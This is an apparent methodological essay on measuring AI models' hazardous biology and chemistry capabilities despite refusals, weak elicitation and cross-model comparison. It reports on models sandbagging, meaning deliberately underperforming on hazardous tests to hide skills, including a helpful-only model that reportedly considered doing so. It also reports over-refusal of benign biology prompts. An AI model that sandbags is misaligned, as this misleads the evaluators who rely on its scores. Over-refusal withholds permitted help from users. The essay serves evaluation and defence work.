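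The 75% rests on only 40 answers, so its 95% margin of error is about 13 points. The bounds also have sampling error because they describe only these 100 items, and this adds roughly 5 points to the upper bound. *ABC-Bench* (Liu and colleagues) leaves refusals out of its scores and marks a result as low-confidence when the model refused at least half the samples, which would include the 75% here.

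The lower bound is often too pessimistic. On multiple-choice questions with four options, blind guessing would get about 15 of the 60 refused items right, so a floor of 45% would be more realistic than 30%. The upper bound is harder to lower without more information about the refused items.

### When refused items are harder

Leaving refusals out gives a fair estimate of overall ability only if the model would do equally well on the refused items. If U is its accuracy on those items, its score on the whole test would be

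T = A × C + (1 − A) × U

In the example, A is 40% and C is 75%. If U is also 75%, T is 75%. If the refused items are harder and U is 40%, T falls to 54%. If they are easier and U is 90%, T rises to 84%. The refused items make up 60% of the test, so T depends more on U than on C, the accuracy that evaluators can measure.

If each item has a difficulty rating, perhaps from expert scores, evaluators can make a rough correction. Suppose the same test has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones. The model attempts 35 easy items and gets 28 right (80%), but attempts only 5 hard items and gets 2 right (40%). That is still 30 correct answers out of 40, or 75%. Giving the two halves equal weight, as the full test does, lowers the estimate to 60%. The uncorrected score is higher because the model refused more of the hard items. The corrected estimate is imprecise, though, because one more correct answer among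 the five hard items attempted would raise it to 70%.

It also assumes that refused items are no harder than answered ones with the same rating, which may be false if models refuse the items most specific to the hazard. The expert rating would then not reflect the knowledge that evaluators want to test.

Models also differ in which items they refuse. Marshall and colleagues found that the largest pattern across all 52 models in their study was how often a model refused, which accounted for 61% of the variation. The next pattern accounted for 10% and was related to whether the refused prompts were practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models more often refused conceptual questions as well. If practical items are harder, excluding refusals will inflate the accuracy of a model that refuses mainly those items, so two models' accuracy on attempted items may not be comparable.

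Evaluators can compare two models on only the items that both attempted. This makes the comparison fair but may leave few items. Marshall and colleagues found that cautious models tended to refuse nearly everything that less cautious ones refused, as well as other items. The shared items would then be roughly those that the more cautious model attempted, which are probably the least informative about hazardous capability.

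### What refusal benchmarks measure

*BioSecBench-Refusal* and *BioTIER* measure how often models attempt biological requests, not whether the resulting work is correct. They help evaluators estimate how many results a capability test will lose to refusals.

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, the concealed-hazard tasks look ordinary until the agent analyses the attached data, such as a protein sequence. Combinations of model and agent software that refused more of these tasks also refused more of the routine ones, with a correlation of 0.91. *BioSecBench-Refusal* concludes that the surface wording of the request triggered refusals in both kinds of task.

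That explanation is plausible, but the correlation supports it less than it appears to. The 16 combinations involve only ten models from four developers, and half of the combinations use Anthropic models. Models from a developer with strict safeguards would refuse more of both sets whatever triggered the refusals, and that alone could produce a high correlation.

An agent may fail to refuse a concealed-hazard task because it knows too little biology to recognise the toxin, so the concealed-hazard set measures hazard recognition as well as refusal. These hazards take extended analysis to find, while the routine tasks contain more words that might trigger a filter. A higher refusal rate on routine tasks therefore doesn't show that a model judges them to be more dangerous.

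The team also asked agents to judge whether each task should go ahead, without doing it. GPT-5.5 with one of its two agent programs then refused 60% of the routine tasks. The filter accounted for 40 percentage points, as before, and the model's own refusals for the other 20, compared with 4 when it was asked to do the tasks. The model's biological ability presumably did not change between the two versions, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of that ability.

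*BioTIER* uses more direct, short requests with no attached data to analyse. It has 398 high-risk prompts that models should refuse for general users and 144 benign prompts that they should answer. Refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A response that gives the requested information with a warning doesn't count as a refusal. Responses aren't scored for accuracy, so a confidently wrong answer is scored the same as a useful one.

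The benign set shows whether a model refuses because of the hazard or refuses biology questions in general. Most models answered more than 98% of the set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused almost 24%, mainly harmless questions about risky topics. Evaluators should therefore expect it to refuse some control tasks that closely resemble hazardous ones.

The benign prompts are only a rough guide to refusal on control tasks, because they are generally shorter and more conceptual than the high-risk prompts. No model refused more than a quarter of the benign prompts, whereas one combination in *BioSecBench-Refusal* refused 74% of routine research tasks. Some of that difference reflects a looser definition of harmless work, since *BioSecBench-Refusal* doesn't claim that its routine tasks are perfectly safe. But a model that answers nearly every benign question may still refuse a long control task with data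 files.

Refusal tests can also show that refusal is an unlikely explanation for a poor result. Weidener and colleagues wrote 15 prompts that any well-calibrated model should refuse and ran each five times. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused in only 1 of the 75 runs. If one of these models does badly on a hazardous task through the same service, evaluators should first consider whether the model lacks the ability or the test is flawed.

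Developers can publish refusal and capability results together, as *Beam Model Technical Report* does. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts in *BioTIER*, the second-highest rate among the 13 models compared. A low score for Beam on open-ended hazardous questions would therefore be hard to interpret without a count of refusals.

### Testing a helpful-only model

Developers can avoid most of these problems by testing a helpful-only version. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) uses the term "pre-mitigation" for research models that lack the additional safety training of the released versions. OpenAI tried to test the worst known case by adding custom training, software and prompts, but still described its results as a lower bound on risk.

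A helpful-only model can be a poor stand-in for the released model because the training that removes refusals can also lower capability. McCaslin and colleagues point to two chemical and biological evaluations in OpenAI's report on o1 in which the safeguarded version scored higher than the pre-mitigation version. A developer that tested only the pre-mitigation version would have underestimated what o1 could do.

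Those two results suggest a loss of capability but don't prove one. OpenAI post-trained the two versions differently, so they may have differed in more than their willingness to answer. Chance could also explain a small gap.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes an experiment in which a little further training sharply reduced several models' refusals but barely changed their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry or their scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In both tests, however, the model chooses among short answers. The same training might still harm performance on a task with dozens of steps, where small errors accumulate.

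Evaluators can measure the loss directly by giving both versions the same harmless control tasks, chosen so that neither version refuses them. Any difference in scores then reflects a difference in capability or chance. Suppose the results look like this, with 100 items in each set.

| | Control | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded version | 80% | 20%, with 70 items refused |
| Helpful-only version | 70% | 50%, with none refused |

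The helpful-only version scores 10 points lower on the control, so its 50% on the hazardous items probably understates the released model's ability. We can roughly correct for this on the log-odds scale from the previous section, where the control scores are 1.39 and 0.85, a loss of 0.54. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and adding 0.54 gives an estimate of about 63%. This lies within the bounds from the safeguarded version, which are 20% and 90%.

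This correction assumes that the extra training harms hazardous skills as much as harmless ones. It may harm them less, or even improve hazardous scores, if the training data include detailed answers to harmful requests. Evaluators can check by comparing the two versions on the 30 hazardous items that the safeguarded version attempted. If the safeguarded version got 20 right and the helpful-only version got 17, the loss would be close to the loss on the control. With so few items, the check would catch only a large discrepancy.

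The control set also needs enough items. If the two versions' results are independent, a 10-point difference on 100 items has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the loss might not be real. With 400 items, the margin falls to about 6 points. Comparing the two versions item by item should narrow it further. Harmless items are much easier to write and share than hazardous ones, so developers have little excuse for a small control set.

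Developers should report results for both versions whatever the control shows. If the safeguarded version scores higher on a hazardous test even with its refusals counted as failures, as may have happened with o1, a rule-out claim has to be based on that score. If the helpful-only version scores higher, its score is the better basis, once corrected for any loss on the control.

### Multiple-choice and open answers

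The answer format also affects refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The questions came from WMDP, a public set of 3,668 items that tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama refused about 10% of the open-ended questions and Qwen about 1%, but both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions.

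Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions did not predict which questions a model would refuse in the open-ended format. A high multiple-choice score is therefore evidence that a model has the knowledge, but little evidence of whether it would refuse an ordinary user. A low multiple-choice score is easier to interpret than a low open-ended score because it includes few refusals. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing multiple-choice safety scores with open-ended tests.

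The finding may not extend to the largest models. It comes from one question set, and the evidence about the internal cause was much clearer for Llama than for Qwen. The researchers also identified open refusals by searching for set phrases, the method that missed hedged refusals in Weidener and colleagues' comparison, so the true refusal rates may be higher.

The same data allow a rare test of selection bias. Both models answered the multiple-choice versions of refused questions correctly about as often as those of questions they never refused, and slightly more often in several subject areas. The refused questions were therefore not noticeably harder for these models, so leaving refusals out of an open test would have introduced little bias from difficulty. This result may not extend to long laboratory-planning tasks, where the most hazardous items may also demand the most skill.

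## Checking whether the test brought out the model's ability

A model may score well below its ability even when it refuses nothing. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites an observation by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed in a better set-up. A low score on a test of hazardous capability therefore applies only to the set-up used, and evaluators need evidence that this set-up was good enough to show what the model can do.

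### What holds scores down

How much ability a test brings out depends a lot on the skill of the person writing the prompts. In Anthropic's chemical red-teaming of Claude Mythos 5.1, two experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. The three may have drawn out different abilities or graded differently, and three ratings are too few to tell. Anthropic also found that better prompts and software partly fixed the model's weaknesses, but gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. Weaknesses that remain after such effort are more likely to be real limits of the model.

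Software faults can lower scores without anyone noticing. While preparing the tests for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic fixed tool-call errors that had affected its earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected scores were only slightly different, but the errors had not been apparent from the original scores, and a larger fault could have gone unnoticed too.

A model sometimes does the work but loses marks because of how it presents the answer. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one long virology task, just under Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability, while the older Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.82. Anthropic attributed the difference to shorter answers that skipped small steps that earn marks, rather than to a real loss of ability. Prompting the model to include every step might have removed the difference.

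Giving a model more resources can also lower its score. In another of Anthropic's tests, models predict whether altered versions of a harmless virus's protein shell will assemble. Four earlier models did worse when given extra training data from a different type of the virus, while Mythos 5's performance stayed stable. Evaluators should therefore try several set-ups and report the best result, because the set-up with the most resources may not produce it.

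### Positive controls

Laboratories typically catch faulty tests by running a positive control, a sample that should definitely give a positive result, alongside the unknown sample. If the control comes back negative, the test has failed, and a negative result for the unknown sample is not evidence that the sample is negative.

Control tasks can serve the same purpose. Evaluators choose harmless tasks that the model has already solved elsewhere, then run them with the same software, limits and marking as the hazardous tasks. If the model fails the harmless tasks, the set-up is faulty and the hazardous score is invalid. Evaluators can therefore tell whether a model that fails both tasks in the earlier table of outcomes is weak or was badly tested.

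Evaluators need to decide beforehand what score on the control tasks counts as failing. Suppose a model normally solves 90% of these tasks, and evaluators run 50 of them. It would solve fewer than 40 by chance only about 1% of the time, so a score below 40 is a good reason to stop and look for a fault.

A positive control detects only the faults it shares with the hazardous test. If the control takes 20 steps and the hazardous task takes 200, the control won't reveal that the model keeps running out of time on the hazardous task. It also won't reveal a file missing from the hazardous task alone.

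For the same reason, ordinary science benchmarks are only informal controls. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, lists the model's scores on harmless tests including bioinformatics (77.6%), organic chemistry (69%) and troubleshooting molecular biology protocols (70%). If a model with those scores fails completely at hazardous biology, general weakness is probably not the reason. But the scores come from separate tests, so they don't show that the software for the hazardous tests worked.

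### Raising the budget in steps

Running the controls first takes little effort and avoids wasting hazardous runs on a broken set-up. Once the model passes them, evaluators can run the hazardous tasks and read transcripts of the failed runs. They should look for faults that the model didn't cause, such as broken tools, missing files, cut-off answers and correct work that the marking program rejected. If they read 60 failed runs chosen at random and find no such faults, these faults probably account for less than 5% of all failures. If they find any, they should fix the cause and repeat the affected runs.

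Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (word fragments) a model may read and write, and the next step is to raise that limit. They can double it several times, keep everything else the same, and plot the control and hazardous scores at each level. These invented results show three patterns.

| Tokens allowed per task | 500,000 | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P, control | 50% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
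| Model P, hazardous | 25% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Model Q, control | 50% | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Model Q, hazardous | 25% | 26% | 25% | 26% |
| Model R, control | 30% | 42% | 54% | 66% |
| Model R, hazardous | 10% | 16% | 25% | 36% |

Model P's curves stay 25 points apart at every token budget, or between 1.0 and 1.1 in log-odds. The extra tokens help both tasks equally, so the original 25% on the hazardous tasks was partly due to a tight budget. Both curves then level off, so 50% is a reasonable estimate of what the model can do on the hazardous tasks in this set-up. The remaining gap could reflect a specific weakness or harder items, and expert scores on the same pairs can help show which.

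Model Q's score on the hazardous tasks stays flat while its control score rises. We would expect this if the model lacked a fact it couldn't work out by reasoning, but sandbagging or a fault only in the hazardous tasks would produce the same pattern. Evaluators can test this by giving the model the missing information in a secure setting. If its score jumps, it probably lacked the knowledge, and if not, they should suspect one of the other causes.

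Neither curve has levelled off for model R, so the test hasn't reached the limit of either skill. Each doubling of the token budget adds about 0.5 to the log-odds of both scores. If that continued for two more doublings, the hazardous score would rise from 36% to about 62%. The trend might not continue, but 36% is still only a lower bound, so it can't support a rule-out claim. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have judged R the least capable of the three models on hazardous tasks, but by 4 million R had overtaken Q.

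Deciding that a curve has levelled off may take more data than people expect. With 100 items and independent runs, the margin of error on P's rise from 48% to 50% is about 14 points, so its hazardous score could still be climbing fairly quickly. Using the same items at every budget and running each item several times both narrow the margin.

Evaluators should also record how many runs reach the limit. If hardly any do, raising it is unlikely to help. If many do, evaluators should be able to tell from the transcripts whether the model was making progress or repeating itself, as GPT-6.1-sol did in *SEAM*.

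### The RNA task in the review of Mythos 5.1

In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the published evidence behind Anthropic's chemical and biological risk determination for Mythos 5.1. They agreed that the model was unlikely to cross the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But they criticised Anthropic for relying heavily on a small number of experts and for not disclosing any outside assessment. They also suspected that poor elicitation had lowered the model's score on one automated test.

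In that test, an RNA design task, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment, predicts the scores of other sequences, and designs new ones that should score highly. Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics had previously given the task to 57 people and told them to spend no more than two to three hours on it. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and 1 million tokens.

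The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times more resources than the model. They priced a million tokens at $50 and the time of a comparable Anthropic scientist at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, the labour would have cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens. The reviewers did not explain why their range was lower, although including the cost of the model's graphics processor would reduce the ratio.

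Cost is a rough way to compare effort. Matching the human budget would make the comparison fairer, but a rule-out claim depends on whether the model would do better with a larger budget. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how scores change as it grows, or justify the current level. They acknowledged that they couldn't be certain the elicitation was poor without more information.

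According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 beat the 75th percentile of human participants on this task in both design and prediction, and one of its eight runs beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic also set a higher threshold, which requires the model's average to beat the best human, and does not claim that Mythos 5.1 reached it. The worry is therefore that a tight budget kept the model from reaching that threshold.

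Anthropic ran a version with 2 million tokens and 24 hours of tool use, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the baseline result was not the most the model could achieve. But this version also gave the model eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, with their scores, so the improvement could have come from the reports, the larger budget or both. Running the larger budget without the reports would separate the two effects, and testing a few more budgets would produce the curve the reviewers wanted.

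Even a full curve would not settle the CB-2 question. Anthropic describes success on the RNA task as a necessary but insufficient sign of the ability to design novel biological sequences, and it bases its judgment mainly on weaknesses that experts saw in red-teaming. The task is also closer to a control than to a hazardous task, since the model has no information about what the sequences do. Its curve would show how much a larger budget helps with sequence design in general, but evaluators would still need a curve from a hazardous task for comparison.

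### Sandbagging on hazardous tasks only

Controls are poor at detecting a model that underperforms only on hazardous tasks. Such a model would pass the positive control but fail the hazardous tasks, even as the budget rose. Model Q's results are as consistent with this kind of underperformance as with a lack of knowledge.

Experiments cited in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) show that frontier models can underperform on capability tests in ways that hide dangerous skills while still performing well elsewhere. In ordinary testing, Anthropic observed that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing harmful biology tasks or underperforming on them, and that the later Mythos 5.1 version behaved similarly.

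Multiple-choice tests can provide one kind of evidence that controls don't, which is a score well below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from clinical tests for people who may be feigning an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers will score at about chance, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognises the right answers and avoids them. On 100 questions with four options each, someone guessing would get 15 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Before concluding that a model is avoiding the right answers, evaluators need to rule out a faulty answer key and wrong options that appeal to anyone with a common misconception.

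However, a score at chance doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. In the same study, small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions rather than systematically avoid the right answer. If the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, a model that always picks the same position will score 25%, the average score for random guessing. Evaluators can shuffle the options and see whether the model's choices follow the content or the position. This check isn't conclusive, because a model that doesn't know the answers may also favour one position. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) also cautions that a sophisticated model could make its pattern of answers look normal.

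Evaluators can also compare results across item difficulty. A model with partial knowledge might get 70% of easy items, 40% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones. A model that gets 40% at every level has the same average, but its pattern is much more unusual, especially if its control scores fall with difficulty as usual. Formatting problems can also flatten the pattern, so evaluators should check the transcripts before they suspect sandbagging. A model that fails an easy hazardous item but uses the same fact correctly in a harmless task would be stronger evidence of sandbagging.

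Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 500 randomly chosen transcripts from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 on its automated CB-1 tests. A grading model rated none of them above 1 out of 10. By the same arithmetic as before, sandbagging that the grader would recognise probably affected fewer than 0.6% of those runs. The audit also covered 300 cyber transcripts, but not the RNA task or the red-teaming sessions. It would miss a model that made its deliberate failures look genuine.

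Evaluators with access to a model's weights can also add random noise to them. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it can disrupt deliberate underperformance and raise the score. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reports significant increases in all 17 model-benchmark pairs tested. Noise did not noticeably improve the same models' scores when they were answering at full ability.

Further training is the most promising check so far, although it restores ability better than it identifies sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, two of which underperformed on purpose. The testers classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once they could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every underperforming model. It sometimes also raised the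 scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a jump in score did not prove sandbagging.

Training on demonstrations from tasks where the models were not underperforming did not restore their performance, so evaluators probably can't restore a hidden hazardous skill by training on harmless controls. The results may also be optimistic, because Taylor and colleagues trained their models to underperform, and a model that sandbags without such training may be harder to restore. If training on one demonstration raises a model's score on a hazardous task from 25% to 60%, any rule-out claim has to be based on the 60% score, whether the model had been sandbagging or had only misunderstood the task.

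## Comparing hazardous scores with general capability across models

Evaluators with scores for many models can estimate how well a model of a given general capability usually does on hazardous tasks, then check whether a particular model does better or worse. Unlike a matched control, which compares one model's results on two tasks, this method doesn't require matched pairs, and many of the scores already exist. But the result depends heavily on which models and benchmarks the evaluators include.

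### Calculating a residual

Evaluators first build a general-capability score from several ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of reasoning, coding and mainstream science. Some benchmarks are harder than others, and scores vary more on some than on others, so evaluators express each result as the number of standard deviations above or below the models' average score on that benchmark. They then average these numbers for each model and can rescale the averages to run from 0 to 100.

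Next, they plot the models' hazardous scores against their general scores and fit a straight line. They should leave out the model under test, which would otherwise pull the line towards itself. The line gives an expected hazardous score, and the residual is the part of the actual score that general capability does not predict:

residual = actual hazardous score − expected hazardous score

Suppose the line is

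hazardous = 5 + 0.8 × general

and the residuals have a standard deviation of 6 points.

| | General | Expected hazardous | Actual hazardous | Residual | Residual / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 70 | 61 | 45 | −16 | −2.7 |
| Model N | 20 | 21 | 20 | −1 | −0.2 |

Model N has the lower hazardous score, but that score is about what we would expect from such a weak model. If an upgrade raised N's general score to 70, the line would predict a hazardous score of 61. Model M already has a general score of 70, but its hazardous score is 16 points below the line, so something besides general weakness is probably lowering it. A model with a general score of 40 and a hazardous score of 52 is 15 points above the line.

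M's shortfall could still come from refusals, so evaluators should use the bounds from the earlier section to calculate a range for the residual. If M refused 26% of the items, its score could range from 45% to 71%, and its residual from −16 to +10.

Chance is another possible explanation. If the residuals follow a bell curve, only about 0.4% of models would fall 16 or more points short. But someone who searches 30 models for the most striking residual has about an 11% chance of finding at least one that low.

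The line is also only an estimate. Suppose the other models' general scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 15. With 20 such models, the 95% margin around M's expected score of 61 is about 13 or 14 points, so M's score of 45 is just outside it. With eight models, the margin grows to about 17 points, and M's score falls within it.

### How closely hazardous knowledge follows general capability

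In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks followed general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress in safety. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU (academic questions), MedQA (medical exam questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics). They standardised these scores and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varied most between models. They used this sum as each model's capability score, and it captured 70.8% of the variation across the benchmarks.

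Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this general capability score with their ranking on WMDP, the public set of questions on hazardous knowledge. The correlations were −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity. These values are negative because the researchers reversed WMDP's scoring, giving models lower marks for more right answers, so that a higher score would mean a safer model on every benchmark. In terms of accuracy, the correlations are positive, and more capable models knew more of the hazardous material.

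WMDP behaved much like another general benchmark. The capability score is a component that captures 70.8% of the variation in 12 benchmarks, so its typical correlation with each of them is about 0.84 (the square root of 0.708). The hazardous biology questions followed the score about as closely as those benchmarks did. This comparison is approximate because the WMDP figures are rank correlations.

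Residuals can be sizeable even when hazardous scores correlate strongly with general capability. If the correlation is r, the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − r²) times that of the original scores. For r = 0.875 this factor is 0.48, so hazardous scores with a standard deviation of 12 points would leave residuals with a standard deviation of about 6. The correlations are high partly because the models varied widely, from Qwen-1.5 with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B. General capability would predict hazardous scores much less well among models of similar capability.

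Those models are now old, but *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer check of 12 commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. Each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry. Most of the questions cover ordinary science, and 304 are specific to a hazard. The models' ranking on those 304 questions was nearly the same as on the full set, with a correlation of 0.93. Accuracy on the hazard-specific questions was lower by 3.8 points on average and by 7.3 points at most.

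Few of the differences between models are clearly larger than chance variation. A score on 304 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 5 points. The model with the largest drop lost 3.5 points more than the average. GPT-4o gained 1.3 points, about 5 points better than the average change, but one such result among 12 models is not surprising. Jin and colleagues' results therefore fit the older finding that general scientific knowledge predicts most of a model's score on hazardous questions.

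The check is weaker for biology, since 265 of the 304 questions are on chemistry. Including the hazardous questions in the full set raises the correlation slightly, and including GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is far weaker than the other models, probably raises it more. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the result may not extend to long laboratory-planning tasks.

Developers sometimes make the same comparison informally. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* compares its model, CWM, with three open models that it describes as similarly capable. CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, while the others scored 83.2% to 86.4%. In chemistry, it scored 64.6%, close to Qwen3-Coder's 65.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The biology gap looks real, but if the models are similarly capable mainly in coding, CWM might simply know less biology in general.

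### Testing for a separate skill

If general capability predicts most of a hazardous score, the rest might be a separate skill or noise. Two ideas from psychology help to tell which. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed that tests of the same trait should agree with each other (now called convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different traits (discriminant validity). They also recommended measuring every trait by every method, since two tests can agree just because they share a format.

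Suppose evaluators test models on hazardous and ordinary chemistry, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions for each. If scores on the two hazardous tests correlate at 0.85 despite their different formats, while scores on the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.60, hazardous chemistry looks like a distinct skill. If the figures are reversed, the scores mostly reflect how well models handle each format.

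Raw scores on different hazardous tests will usually correlate because strong models do well on everything. Comparing residuals, the differences between actual scores and those predicted from general capability, is a stricter check. If model M scores 16 points lower than predicted on one hazardous test and 13 lower on another with different questions and a different format, its weakness is probably real. If it instead scores 2 points higher than predicted on the second test, noise or a fault in the first test is more likely.

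Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using one general score, since benchmarks with different labels mostly measure the same differences between models. It also means that evaluators will struggle to use scores from many models to divide general capability into separate parts.

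Across benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The strongest divide was between benchmarks marked by a language model and all the others. A residual could easily reflect this difference in format. If a language model marks the hazardous test while the general score comes from multiple-choice questions, a model that writes poor open answers will fall below the fitted line however much it knows. As with matched pairs, the harmless tests need the same format as the hazardous one.

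Item response theory is a way to analyse answers question by question instead of comparing total scores. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. Jin and colleagues use a version for questions with four options, where a model can guess right a quarter of the time:

P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 80% if its ability is one unit higher and about 45% if it is one unit lower. The method gives every model a standard error. It can also put scores from different sets of questions on one scale if the sets share some questions.

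Evaluators can test whether hazardous and harmless questions require separate abilities by adapting a method that Desai and colleagues used on pairs of ordinary benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first with one ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate estimate for each. Accuracy was the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one. Separate estimates improved accuracy by only 0.011 on average when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark. The improvement was 0.062 when tests of refusing harmful requests were paired with tests of refusing harmless ones. If separate estimates hardly improve predictions for a set of hazardous questions, evaluators have little reason to treat its score as a measure of risk-specific capability.

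Factor analysis estimates a few underlying factors that would explain why models' scores on many tests rise and fall together. It separates this shared variation from variation peculiar to one test. If several hazardous tests share a second factor after the general one, they probably measure something in common besides general capability. With only one hazardous test, factor analysis can't separate a real hazardous skill from the quirks of that test. The method also needs many more models than tests.

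### A caution from agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparisons of this kind can go wrong. It audits four benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. The paper covers agent safety in general rather than chemistry or biology, but evaluators of hazardous capability face the same statistical problems.

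One of the benchmarks was *AgentHarm*, a set of malicious tasks such as fraud and harassment. Wang and colleagues define a model's safety score as one minus the average share of each task's requirements that the model fulfils. *AgentHarm* also records whether the model refused, but Wang and colleagues don't include this in the safety score. A model that attempts fraud but fulfils none of the task's requirements therefore gets the same score as one that refuses.

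Llama-3.1-8B had the highest safety score of the 18 models in the main comparison, at 0.89. It is a weak model that scored 30.4% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which guessing would give 25%. Only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid on another of the benchmarks, which tests resistance to malicious instructions hidden in an agent's data. Some of its apparent safety on *AgentHarm* may therefore come from failing to use the tools properly. Weak models don't always get high safety scores, though. Mistral-Nemo did even worse on GPQA and scored only 0.35 for safety.

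Wang and colleagues used partial correlation to control for general capability, which they measured by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on general capability and on two other measures, predicted each of those two rankings from the general capability ranking, and correlated the residuals. In effect, they tested whether models that looked safer than expected for their general capability on one measure also did on the other.

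Scores on *AgentHarm* and a separate test of harmful compliance had a partial correlation of 0.72 across 19 models, controlling for MMLU and GPQA. This is evidence that both tests measure willingness to help with harm. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resampled by developer rather than by individual model. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge rather than tool use, so controlling for them can't fully remove the effect of failed attempts.

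Early results from a few models were misleading. R-Judge, another of the benchmarks, asks models to judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. In the first seven models, those that correctly identified more of the harmless records as safe seemed to behave less safely on *AgentHarm*, with a correlation of −0.64. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random seven-model samples from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

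The correlation between general capability and the share of harmless records that models correctly passed was 0.85 in the first nine models, when measured by MMLU, but 0.16 in 20. An evaluator who had stopped at nine would have concluded that the ability to recognize harmless records came largely from general capability. Wang and colleagues estimate that even a sample of 18 models would reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger.

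### What can distort a residual

A line fitted across models can depend heavily on one of them, as Jin and colleagues' published scores show. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.6% on their chemistry questions and 78.4% on their biology questions, which are mostly ordinary science. A line fitted to the other 11 models predicts a biology score of about 85%, so Opus 4.8 falls 7 points short. GPT-3.5-Turbo largely determines the slope because it scored only 44% in chemistry, while the rest scored between 63% and 80%. Without that model, the slope rises from 0.64 to 1.06 and the shortfall grows to 9 points.

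Neither shortfall clearly exceeds the margin of error of about 10 points. Even a real shortfall might not mean that Opus 4.8 knows less biology, because Jin and colleagues count empty replies as wrong. In a separate test of conversations that escalated towards harmful requests, 78.6% of the turns with Opus 4.8 got an empty reply, which Jin and colleagues attribute to filtering. A filter may also have blocked some of the biology questions.

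Models from one developer aren't independent either. They often share training data, filters and refusal policies, so they may all lie above the line or all below it. Suppose 20 models come from five developers, four from each, and residuals within a developer correlate at 0.5. For estimating an average residual, they provide only as much information as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 8 independent models. Wang and colleagues found clear differences in safety between developers whose models had similar general scores. When evaluators fit the line, they should leave out all models from the developer of the model under test. They should also drop each of the other developers in turn and check how much the residual changes.

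Excluding developers from the fit won't help if they all followed the same practice. If most of them filtered hazardous material out of their training data, the fitted line describes filtered models, and another filtered model won't fall below it.

Saturated benchmarks create false residuals. Suppose two models both score 95 on a saturated general scale, although one is much more capable. The fitted line predicts 81 for each on the hazardous tasks. If the stronger model scores 88 because it is better at everything, the extra 7 points will look like risk-specific capability. Saturation of the hazardous test has the opposite effect. If faulty questions keep every model at or below 75, a model with a general score of 95 will fall at least 6 points below the predicted 81, however capable it is.

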